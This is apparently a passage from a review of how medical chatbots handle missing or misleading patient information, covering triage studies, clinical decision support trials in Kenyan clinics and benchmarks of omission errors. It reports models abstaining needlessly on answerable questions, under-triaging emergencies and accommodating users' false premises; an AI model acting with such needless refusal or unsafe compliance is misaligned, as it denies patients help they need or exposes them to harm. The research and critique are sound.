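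In medicine the order of the questions also mattered. In Huang and colleagues' decision tree for pelvic pain, for example, the right examination depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic. Models that asked questions in the wrong order reached the right conclusion less often, even when they eventually obtained every necessary fact. The simulated cases treated every question as equally burdensome, so they do not measure how well models weigh a quick question against an invasive test.

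### Too much caution is also a fault

A model could pass many abstention tests by refusing to decide anything. In one version of Machcha and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B, one of the small models they studied, abstained on 66% of questions with the key clue removed, but also on 56% of the complete questions. Offering the option to abstain cut its correct answers to the complete questions from 46% to 25%.

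Needless questions can also harm patients. They delay help in an emergency, and a model that keeps requesting tests may expose a patient to an invasive procedure that could not change the treatment. Watanabe and colleagues cite research on medical training in which experts focused on the information they needed for a decision, while trainees collected more unnecessary information. Factor coverage bias could lead to needless questions as well as premature closure, because a case with few facts can look incomplete even when those facts are enough for a decision.

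Caution can also replace one kind of mistake with another. *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) tested whether three models could tell when missing evidence justifies the answer "no", using questions from outside medicine. A medical equivalent would be a medicines list that does not mention warfarin, an anticoagulant, which shows that the patient does not take it only if the list is complete. With a simple prompt, the models tended to answer "no" too readily. Encouraging them to abstain reduced those mistakes, but they then answered "unknown" more often when the evidence did support a "no".

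A useful test therefore has to report both errors, deciding too soon and holding back needlessly. It also helps to compare models with a crude rule, as Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* does with the rule of escalating every patient. Of 20 models, Llama 3.1 8B came last with −116.6, worse than that rule. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 73.5, but its lead over the next four models, including GPT-6 Astra at 68.8, was too small to separate them. These are among the few results for models from late 2026, and they suggest that the best current models do much better than escalating every patient. However, the benchmark's own maker produced them, and it set aside one group of cases after its scoring rules failed several validation checks, mostly on that group.

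### Are artificial cases a fair test?

A model could do badly on the scoring test and still give sensible advice, or do well on it and miss an ectopic pregnancy, because the test differs from clinical practice. Doctors don't normally compare pairs of two-sentence patient descriptions, and few patients describe themselves as a list of yes-or-no findings. Clinical scores have fixed items and an exact threshold, which a message about stomach pain lacks. Clinicians also reason about what is likely, and would often be right to act before ruling out every remote possibility.

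The scores have the advantage that the right answer can be calculated. It is hard to establish from real records because, as Watanabe and colleagues point out, experts may record the final diagnosis without noting when they thought they had enough information to make it. In Machcha and colleagues' more realistic questions, removing the most important clue was supposed to make a question unanswerable, but the reviewers thought a clinician could still answer 11 of the 49. A test that required abstention on all 49 would have marked a good answer to any of those 11 as a failure.

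The scoring test therefore gives the strongest evidence that models treat having more information as having enough, though only for short cases with explicit rules. Yang and Wu's experiment is weaker evidence on whether models act too soon, because its cases are synthetic and it still doesn't establish for certain what the model should have done. It is more useful for showing that models given the same evidence behave very differently.

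Comparing two cases may also exaggerate the bias. Watanabe and colleagues chose this format partly because it makes superficial cues easier to detect. They have not tested whether a model makes the same mistake when it judges a single patient, or in a conversation, where each reply adds another relevant fact and the model has to judge again whether it can stop.

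## What goes wrong when members of the public ask for advice?

In most tests of medical chatbots, a researcher types in a finished case or another model plays the patient. The University of Oxford study in which two volunteers got opposite advice about the same brain bleed used members of the public instead. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reported the full results in Nature Medicine in February 2026.

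### The Oxford experiment

The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two medical scenarios, drawn at random from ten. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema. Others involved gallstones, pneumonia and a common cold. Participants imagined being the patient, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

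Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+ (which searches the web) or none of these. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

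| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right disposition, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one and was also more likely to name a condition from the doctors' list of dangerous ones. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct disposition, meaning where to go for care. People using the models chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, and all the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

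Communication explains much of the failure to name conditions. On average, the models named a relevant one 94.9% of the time when they had the whole scenario, about 69% of the time in conversation, and the participants then named one about half as often as that. It explains less of the failure on dispositions. The models chose the right disposition only 56.3% of the time even with every fact in front of them, so a participant who had copied out the entire scenario would still often have got the wrong advice. (The scoring was strict here, because a choice one step away from the doctors' counted as wrong.)

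The participants were not ill and were paid £2.25 to take part. Someone in real pain might try harder, or might be too frightened to think clearly. The participants could also reread their symptoms on the screen, whereas a patient first has to notice them. These differences also affected the control group, so the comparison between groups is sound, but the percentages may not apply to real patients.

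### What users left out

The researchers closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message lacked information needed to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, either because the model asked or without prompting, but added none in the other nine. With so few conversations, the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about 35% to 70%.

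One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. Several others mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to discuss. One seems to have held back information so they could check the model's suggestions against it later.

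Users should not be blamed for most of these omissions. Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. Someone asking a chatbot about a headache, for example, may not know that the speed of onset distinguishes a brain bleed from a migraine.

### What the models did not ask

When a user leaves out relevant information, the model has also failed to ask for it, or to ask clearly enough. The Oxford study recorded whether participants supplied enough information but does not report how often the models asked for it, so its results cannot show how much of the failure was due to users and how much to the models.

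*Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) examines only the models' side of the exchange. Four chatbots answered 222 short primary care questions in late 2024, and physicians assessed the replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They judged 21.6% of the replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet problematic, 27.5% from Gemini 1.5 Flash, 31.5% from GPT-4o and 43.2% from Llama (mostly version 3.1). Depending on the chatbot, between 5% and 13.5% of replies were unsafe, meaning that a patient who followed them could come to harm.

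The most common fault was failing to take a history. The chatbots almost always answered at once, so the researchers counted this as a fault only when it made the reply problematic. Some of the physicians' examples show how much can depend on one missing fact:

| Question | Fact the chatbot did not establish | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| What to do about bleeding in pregnancy | How many weeks pregnant the woman is | The likely causes differ greatly between early and late pregnancy |
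| What to do when a child has swallowed a penny | Whether it was certainly a penny, and the only object | A button battery needs emergency removal |
| What to do about a constipated baby | The baby's age | Water is unsafe for babies under six months |
| How to lower blood pressure quickly | Kidney disease and current medicines | Eating more potassium can raise it to a dangerous level |

All four chatbots gave problematic answers to the question about bleeding in pregnancy.

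Only one physician assessed each reply, so some of the ratings may reflect individual taste. No physicians wrote replies for comparison. The questions came from search engines, and people may tell a chatbot more than they type into a search box. But the problems in the examples don't depend on the exact percentages. For instance, a doctor answering a parent's message about a constipated baby would want to know the baby's age.

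### What users did with the answers

On average, the models in the Oxford study suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants then named 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were on the list. They were thus only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. When the researchers asked people to explain their choices, one wrote that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

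The scoring may exaggerate this failure. Participants got full credit if any condition they named was on the list, and wrong answers were not penalized. Someone who copied down everything the model suggested would have scored about as well as the model did in conversation, roughly twice what participants scored. Some may have understood the other suggestions but not bothered to write them down. That cannot fully explain the low scores, since the control group worked under the same rule and did better.

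The models' advice was also sometimes hard to use. In two of the 30 conversations, a model started with a correct suggestion but added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In another, a model recommended that someone in the UK call an incomplete US phone number and also Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Users sometimes corrected the model. When Llama 3 at first misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, the participant guided it to a correct conclusion.

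### Why simulated patients did not reveal the problem

Companies can test a chatbot far more cheaply if another model plays the patient. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, in 300 conversations, to see whether such a test would have revealed the same failures.

The simulated patients did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and choosing the right disposition 57.3% of the time. They were also much more uniform. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right disposition or all ten chose the wrong one. Where simulated patients did 10 percentage points better on dispositions, real participants did only 2 to 3 points better. How well simulated patients named conditions did not predict how well real participants did.

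Exam questions were no better at predicting how users would perform. The researchers selected 236 licensing-exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. These results call for caution about Hx2Dx Arena and similar tests in which a model plays the patient. Such tests can be used to compare how well models ask questions, but they may not show what happens when a person gives a vague reply or ignores good advice. Bean and colleagues want developers to test with real users before release, a recommendation that affects what a safety argument for such an assistant must include.

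### The ChatGPT Health test

Another study in Nature Medicine that month drew more attention. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's health product two days after its launch in January. Doctors wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests and vital signs. The researchers ran each of the 60 versions under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether there was a barrier to care, such as lack of insurance.

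Half of the vignettes had a single correct level of care, and the results for those were as follows.

| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

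The result in the last row made headlines. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot didn't tell users to go to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. However, no users took part, and the 64 responses came from only two medical problems: an asthma attack that was getting worse despite an inhaler, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and the ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

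During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Counting these with the original two emergencies would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. The rate depends almost entirely on which emergencies the researchers chose, so neither figure can be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies. A reviewer quoted in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) objected that the count of 960 responses overstated the amount of evidence, since the 16 conditions mostly left the advice unchanged.

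The asthma result is still alarming. ChatGPT Health identified a buildup of carbon dioxide in the patient's blood, an early sign that breathing is failing, but treated it as less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It gave the same unsafe advice nearly every time.

### Is ChatGPT Health drawn to the middle answer?

Ramaswamy and colleagues attribute the pattern to central-tendency bias, in which answers cluster around the middle of a scale. They suggest that the training data may contain too few very mild and very severe cases.

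The errors in the top and bottom rows of the table cannot establish a tendency to choose the middle levels, because errors in those rows can only go toward the middle. The two middle rows are a better test, because errors there could go either way. Such a tendency would make ChatGPT Health confuse the two middle levels with each other, but 43 of its 46 errors in those rows went outward, to staying at home or to the emergency department. It also made no errors on the textbook emergencies, which is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to choose the most urgent level. A simpler explanation, which the researchers also offer, is that it recognizes emergencies with classic signs and misses those that depend on how the illness is likely to progress.

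Some of the excess caution about mild cases looks instead like a reasonable response to missing facts. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that ChatGPT Health was too cautious in 95.3% of responses to these cases when it had only symptoms and history, but in 34.4% when it also had test results and examination findings. One patient had a sore throat and a slight fever. With a negative test for strep, a bacterial infection, ChatGPT Health always advised staying at home. Without the test, it usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, because strep can look similar. Other mild cases included blood in the urine after exercise and bleeding from the rectum. The answer key recommended staying at home with or without the tests, so advice to see a doctor counted as too cautious even when the results were missing.

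That comparison is the closest the study comes to testing incomplete cases. The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose a level even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The study therefore cannot show whether ChatGPT Health would have noticed that an important fact was missing or asked for it.

### Reassurance from relatives and test results

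Users often pass on other people's opinions along with their symptoms. In vignettes where doctors considered two levels of care acceptable, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual advice in 3.3% of responses, rising to 13.3% when the vignette included a remark from family or friends that minimized the symptoms. According to the abstract, most shifts were toward less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, and eight of the 40 occurred without such a remark. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range the doctors considered acceptable.

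A relative's reassurance had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer. In the more urgent of these, under-triage was slightly less common with the reassurance (13.4%) than without it (17.9%). The study therefore shows that reassurance can change ChatGPT Health's decision in a close case, but found no evidence that it can do so in a clear one.

Reassuring test results may have had a stronger effect. All five unsafe responses about ketoacidosis came from the version of the case that included blood results. ChatGPT Health recognized the condition from those results but cited other values that were still normal as a reason to wait. When it had only the symptoms and history, it sent the patient to the emergency department all 16 times.

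For one patient who reported suicidal thoughts, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the case included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, although the results had no bearing on the danger. The researchers tested more scenarios of this kind and found no consistent rule. The banner appeared for only 4 of 14 scenarios, and in one scenario it appeared only when test results were included.

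### Objections to the test

OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT Health. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that OpenAI was still improving it before a wider release. One of the journal's reviewers had similarly objected that the prompts did not resemble what a real patient would type, and that a free-text reply might contain more hedging than a single letter from A to D.

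In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledged the limits of the format but argued that complete, well-organized vignettes gave ChatGPT Health its best chance, so it was unlikely to do better with real users. That doesn't necessarily follow, because real users who leave something out can still supply it when asked, and the prompt ruled out follow-up questions. Their ketoacidosis results also show that less information sometimes led to safer advice.

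*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of answer format directly. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote an asthma case and had each of five models answer it 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in a free reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care but recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies. GPT-5.2 chose that letter 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times, and both recommended emergency care in all 25 free replies. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

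This result seems to support OpenAI, but the team's second experiment complicates that interpretation. They gave the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in details such as race and relatives' remarks, to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They also had a model rewrite each vignette as a patient might phrase it, keeping all the facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites.

| Wording | Form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, the four emergency vignettes |
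|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's wording | Free reply | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient's wording | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |

Free replies to patients' messages scored slightly worse overall than replies to the original prompt, and much worse on emergencies. But in every emergency they under-triaged, the free reply recommended being seen the same day. The original scale has no such level, so the two models that graded the replies counted this as "within 24–48 hours". Being seen the same day is much safer than waiting until the next, although someone with ketoacidosis needs to go to hospital immediately. The free replies also often made their advice depend on something the patient had to check or report, much like the warning signs in a general answer.

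The critics are therefore right that the 52% figure depends heavily on the format and the choice of cases, but they have not shown that ChatGPT Health gives safe advice in ordinary use. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia. The general-purpose models they tested instead did about as well on the original prompts as ChatGPT Health had (81.8% and 80.0%). Each of their tests also ended after one reply, so OpenAI's main objection, that the product would have asked follow-up questions, remains untested.

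### Are newer models safer?

The Oxford study used models from 2024. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI said it had since corrected some of the problems the study raised. That is plausible, given OpenAI's own report that newer models ask for missing context more often, but a fair test would repeat the experiment with newer models and members of the public.

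*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that did not involve users. In July 2026, the researchers put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1, through the websites that the public uses. A third of the questions described emergencies. Respiratory physicians assessed the free replies without knowing which model had written them.

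| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically acceptable replies | 88.0% | 81.3% | 74.0% |
| Under-triaged emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Same clinical quality when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

These rates correspond to 4, 8 and 11 missed emergencies out of 50 for each model. They suggest that under-triage has persisted in newer models, although they are not comparable with the figures for ChatGPT Health because the cases and scales differ. The last row shows that the clinical assessment of a reply could change from one conversation to the next even when the wording was identical. A small difference in wording may therefore not be the only reason two people get different advice, as the Oxford volunteers given the brain bleed scenario did.

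The researchers excluded questions that were "too incomplete to support a clinical judgement", along with any that lacked a defensible answer. This made the scoring more reliable, but it also removed the messages in which a model most needs to ask for more information. The results therefore apply to emergencies that the patient has described adequately. The models could well do worse on the vaguer messages in the Oxford conversations.

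In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, family physician Kenny Lin notes that patients may not know which information is relevant. He concludes from the Oxford and ChatGPT Health studies that chatbots must get much better at asking the right questions. The Oxford conversations support this conclusion, but the ChatGPT Health study adds little support because its prompt discouraged questions and its worst result came from a case that already included the warning signs.

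### Questions built on a false premise

Some users supply a wrong fact instead of leaving one out. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,103 such questions from a Reddit forum where verified clinicians answer medical questions. The researchers used GPT-5 to search about 33,000 exchanges for those in which the clinician had corrected a mistaken assumption instead of answering the question as asked.

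In one example modeled on these posts, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which is now red, and asks how to remove a splinter. She assumes the splinter is the problem and that she can deal with it at home. But diabetes makes foot infections dangerous, and the researchers' physicians judged that she needed to be seen in person immediately.

The researchers gave 100 of the questions to five models and measured whether they *addressed* a false assumption, by explicitly correcting it, and whether they *accommodated* it, by still giving the advice it called for, such as instructions for removing the splinter. A reply could do both.

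| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Accommodated it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% |
| MedGemma 27B | 71% | 74% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72% | 80% |

GPT-5 must have done both in at least 61 of the 100 replies. It told the woman with diabetes not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red or swollen, then explained how to remove it. Physicians read ten replies in which GPT-5 had corrected an assumption and found that the correction took up no more than 5% of the text in three of them. A worried reader could easily miss such a short correction or follow the instructions anyway.

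Even when the researchers told the models exactly which assumptions were false, GPT-5 accommodated them in 60% of replies and Claude Opus 4.5 in 33%, so failing to recognize the mistake is only part of the problem. Sambara and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training teaches models to treat answering the question as the helpful thing to do. This fits the explanations for why models answer instead of asking for more information.

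The measure of accommodation is strict. A reply that sends the woman to hospital but also describes how to remove a splinter counts as a failure, even if most readers would go to hospital. The researchers did not measure what readers would do. They also chose only questions that clinicians had redirected, so a model that challenged every user's assumptions would score very well. Such a model would be of little use to patients, who are often right about their own bodies.

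### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases, 2025) describes a poisoning in the United States that shows how hard it can be to say afterwards what went wrong. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and he developed hallucinations and worsening paranoia. The doctors diagnosed bromism, which is poisoning by bromide.

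The doctors could not see the man's conversation with ChatGPT, so they could not know what it had told him. He reported reading that bromide could replace chloride, which is true for some purposes, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its reply included bromide and mentioned that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

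The man may never have told ChatGPT that he meant to eat the substitute, or he may have ignored a warning. ChatGPT may also have suggested bromide even though the conversation made clear that he was asking about food. Asking what the substitute was for would have shown whether he wanted it for cleaning or for his diet. The doctors' own attempt makes it plausible that ChatGPT didn't ask, but replies vary with the model and the rest of the conversation, so nobody can tell without the chat.

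## Do clinicians catch the assistant's bad advice?

A clinician who consults a model can examine the patient, order a test and recognize advice that makes no medical sense, which the Oxford volunteers could not do. Developers rely on this and expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, *First, do NOHARM*). The safeguard works only if clinicians reject bad advice and accept good advice, and several studies have measured how often they do each.

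### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship and can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. In 2024 Penda added a button to its electronic records that sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o and displayed the model's advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had pressed the button.

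GPT-4o often worked from an incomplete case. The reviewers judged the clinician's first notes totally inadequate or in need of significant improvement in 341 records (23%), and the model had nothing else to go on. Some of its mistakes involved facts that were missing from the notes or specific to the setting:

- It did not suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right abdomen.
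- It stated that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the notes did not mention hydration at all.
- It flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 meters above sea level, where such a reading is normal.

The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%) and considered 37 of them major safety concerns. The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and omitted critical diagnoses. The harmful advice reached the final notes in 67 cases; clinicians followed it fully in 25 and partly in 42.

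The reviewers also had a safety concern about the clinicians' own plans in 547 of the records, more than a third, before GPT-4o gave any advice. The advice led clinicians to remove the risk completely in 67 of these and partly in 51. (The abstract says the risk was fully removed in all 118.) In one visit, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. GPT-4o identified signs of anemia in her blood count and suggested iron deficiency, which the clinician added to the notes.

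The tool helped remove 118 risks and introduced 67, though these counts don't reflect how serious each risk was. In another 362 records, it gave helpful advice but the clinician kept to the risky plan.

Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient injured by the harmful advice. This is reassuring, but the evidence is limited because there were only 67 patients. Even if each had a 4% risk of harm, the team could plausibly have found no cases.

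### Did clinicians favor the harmful advice?

Clinicians at least partly followed 58% of the harmful advice, but reduced the risk in only 22% of the records that initially contained one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice.

Inertia may explain much of this difference, since clinicians changed nothing in 62% of the visits. If the notes already include an unsuitable antibiotic and GPT-4o endorses it, a clinician who does nothing leaves the harmful advice in the final notes. If GPT-4o recommends against the antibiotic, the same inaction counts as ignoring helpful advice. An audit of the major cases found that in most of them the model had failed to flag something the clinician had already written.

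This explanation makes the clinicians seem less gullible, but no better at supervising the model. A clinician who has just chosen an antibiotic is unlikely to notice that the model should have warned against it. The numbers are also uncertain, because most records had only one reviewer and a single panel member raised 10 of the 37 major concerns. The study had no comparison group of visits without the tool.

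### A tool that interrupts

Penda then rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to request advice. The new version, still based on GPT-4o, checks the notes as the clinician completes each part and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

Missing facts can trigger these warnings. Penda set the tool to show red whenever the notes lacked vital signs, such as temperature and pulse. In early testing, it also showed red for many gaps in the patient's history. Penda found these warnings reasonable but relaxed the threshold, because acting on all of them would have required too large a change in how its clinicians recorded a history. Clinicians may soon ignore an assistant that flags every missing fact.

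In early 2025, Penda randomly gave the new tool to about half of its clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits with and without it. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are calculated from the reductions the study reports.

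| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These benefits are substantial, amounting to one fewer visit with a diagnostic error in every 18 and one fewer with a treatment error in every 14. The drop in history errors is the most relevant to incomplete cases but the hardest to interpret, because the physicians could judge only what the clinician had written. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some may have asked the same questions as before and recorded more of the answers. The physicians also agreed only modestly about which visits contained errors. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

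The tool had little effect until Penda's managers pushed clinicians to use it. In the first weeks, clinicians with the tool left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as clinicians in the other group, where the tool ran but its warnings were hidden. Penda then introduced coaching, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as guides and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others. Before this campaign, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small enough to be due to chance.

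Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. One patient who died was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but the clinician may not have seen them because warnings were not yet reliably visible. The other was a young adult with chest pain. The tool had raised red warnings in this case too, but the clinician did not have access to it and could not see them. In three other reports, the tool could not have helped because the notes lacked the necessary detail or the patient left before care was complete.

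Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. In three cases the tool failed to suggest something safer, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine to a patient in the first three months of pregnancy.

Fewer errors did not clearly improve patients' recovery. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients treated with the tool's help said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated without it, a difference that could be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer the follow-up call. Whether patients seek help elsewhere is also a poor measure of the quality of their care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%).

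### The randomized trial

Penda's next study was designed mainly to measure what happened to patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of Penda's clinical officers to work with or without an almost identical tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

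Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The plausible effects range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely in these clinics, but a small one is possible.

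The tool improved the clinicians' recorded decisions. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan. Patients' antibiotics cost 15 US cents less on average, a saving larger than the 4 cents spent on running the model. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer at Penda who said the tool helped her find an infant's heart defect, and that the child would otherwise have just gone home.

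The experts also examined 1,000 red warnings and what clinicians did about them:

| | Share of the 1,000 warnings |
|---|---|
| Advice definitely or mostly safe | 91.8% |
| Advice neutral | 4.0% |
| Advice somewhat or clearly unsafe | 4.2% |
| Clinician followed the advice fully | 19.5% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Clinician did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Clinician's decision judged unjustified | 71.6% |

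In the unjustified decisions in the last row, clinicians probably most often disregarded good advice or adopted only part of it, rather than accepting bad advice. The experts rated only 42 warnings unsafe and 40 neutral, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned warnings rated safe.

Agweyu and colleagues attributed no serious adverse events to the tool. Fourteen patients with the tool died or were admitted to hospital, compared with 17 without it. The researchers call the assistance safe in their abstract, but they also warn that the trial was too small to detect rare, severe harms. Detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. The review of red warnings also could not reveal dangerous visits in which the tool raised no warning.

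### What models leave out

NOHARM, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, measures both *omission errors* (failing to recommend something the patient needs) and *commission errors* (recommending something that could harm the patient). It consists of 100 cases based on real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus ten variants of each. The researchers compiled 4,249 actions that a doctor might take in these cases, and physicians rated how much good or harm each would do.

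In the version from mid-2026, models made at least one potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. Tools that search medical references before answering made fewer errors than general-purpose models.

Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice did, which supports using models where the alternative is no advice at all. Doing nothing can only cause harm by omission, so only those 37% of cases contained an action that would be severely harmful to leave out. The weakest model's advice risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases. If four-fifths of those involved an omission, the model missed something critical in about half of the cases where that was possible.

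*IatroBench* (2026), which used different scenarios and a different scoring scale, also found that omissions were the larger problem. All six models scored higher for harm by omission than for harm by commission. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 1.13 for omission and 0.09 for commission. Anthropic's Opus had the lowest omission score, but a version of Opus also did the scoring.

NOHARM probably overstates how often omissions would matter in practice. Its automated grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when a model had implied it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counseling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. However, the benchmark also favors models in one respect, because the researchers added missing details to some cases so that the specialists could judge them. Real questions may be less complete.

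### Why an omission is hard to notice

A clinician can check a false statement against the patient, the notes or a reference book. A clinical officer in Nairobi who reads that 95% is an abnormal oxygen level has probably seen that reading in many healthy people. But a plan for the 28-year-old woman could list an ultrasound, blood tests and a surgeon's opinion, all sensible, with nothing to remind the reader of a pregnancy test. To notice the gap, the clinician has to think of the test independently, which the assistant was supposed to help with.

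Wu and colleagues write that "a trusted answer that is incomplete looks identical to one that is comprehensive". Omissions are harder to catch when the assistant is usually right, because a clinician who has found the last 50 answers correct has less reason to check the next one for gaps.

A supervisor who catches most of a model's harmful recommendations can still miss most of its severe errors if many of those errors are omissions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 100 severe errors, of which 80 are omissions and 20 are harmful recommendations. A supervisor who catches 25% of the omissions and 90% of the harmful recommendations will catch 20 omissions and 18 harmful recommendations, or 38 errors in total. Catching every harmful recommendation would raise the total only to 40.

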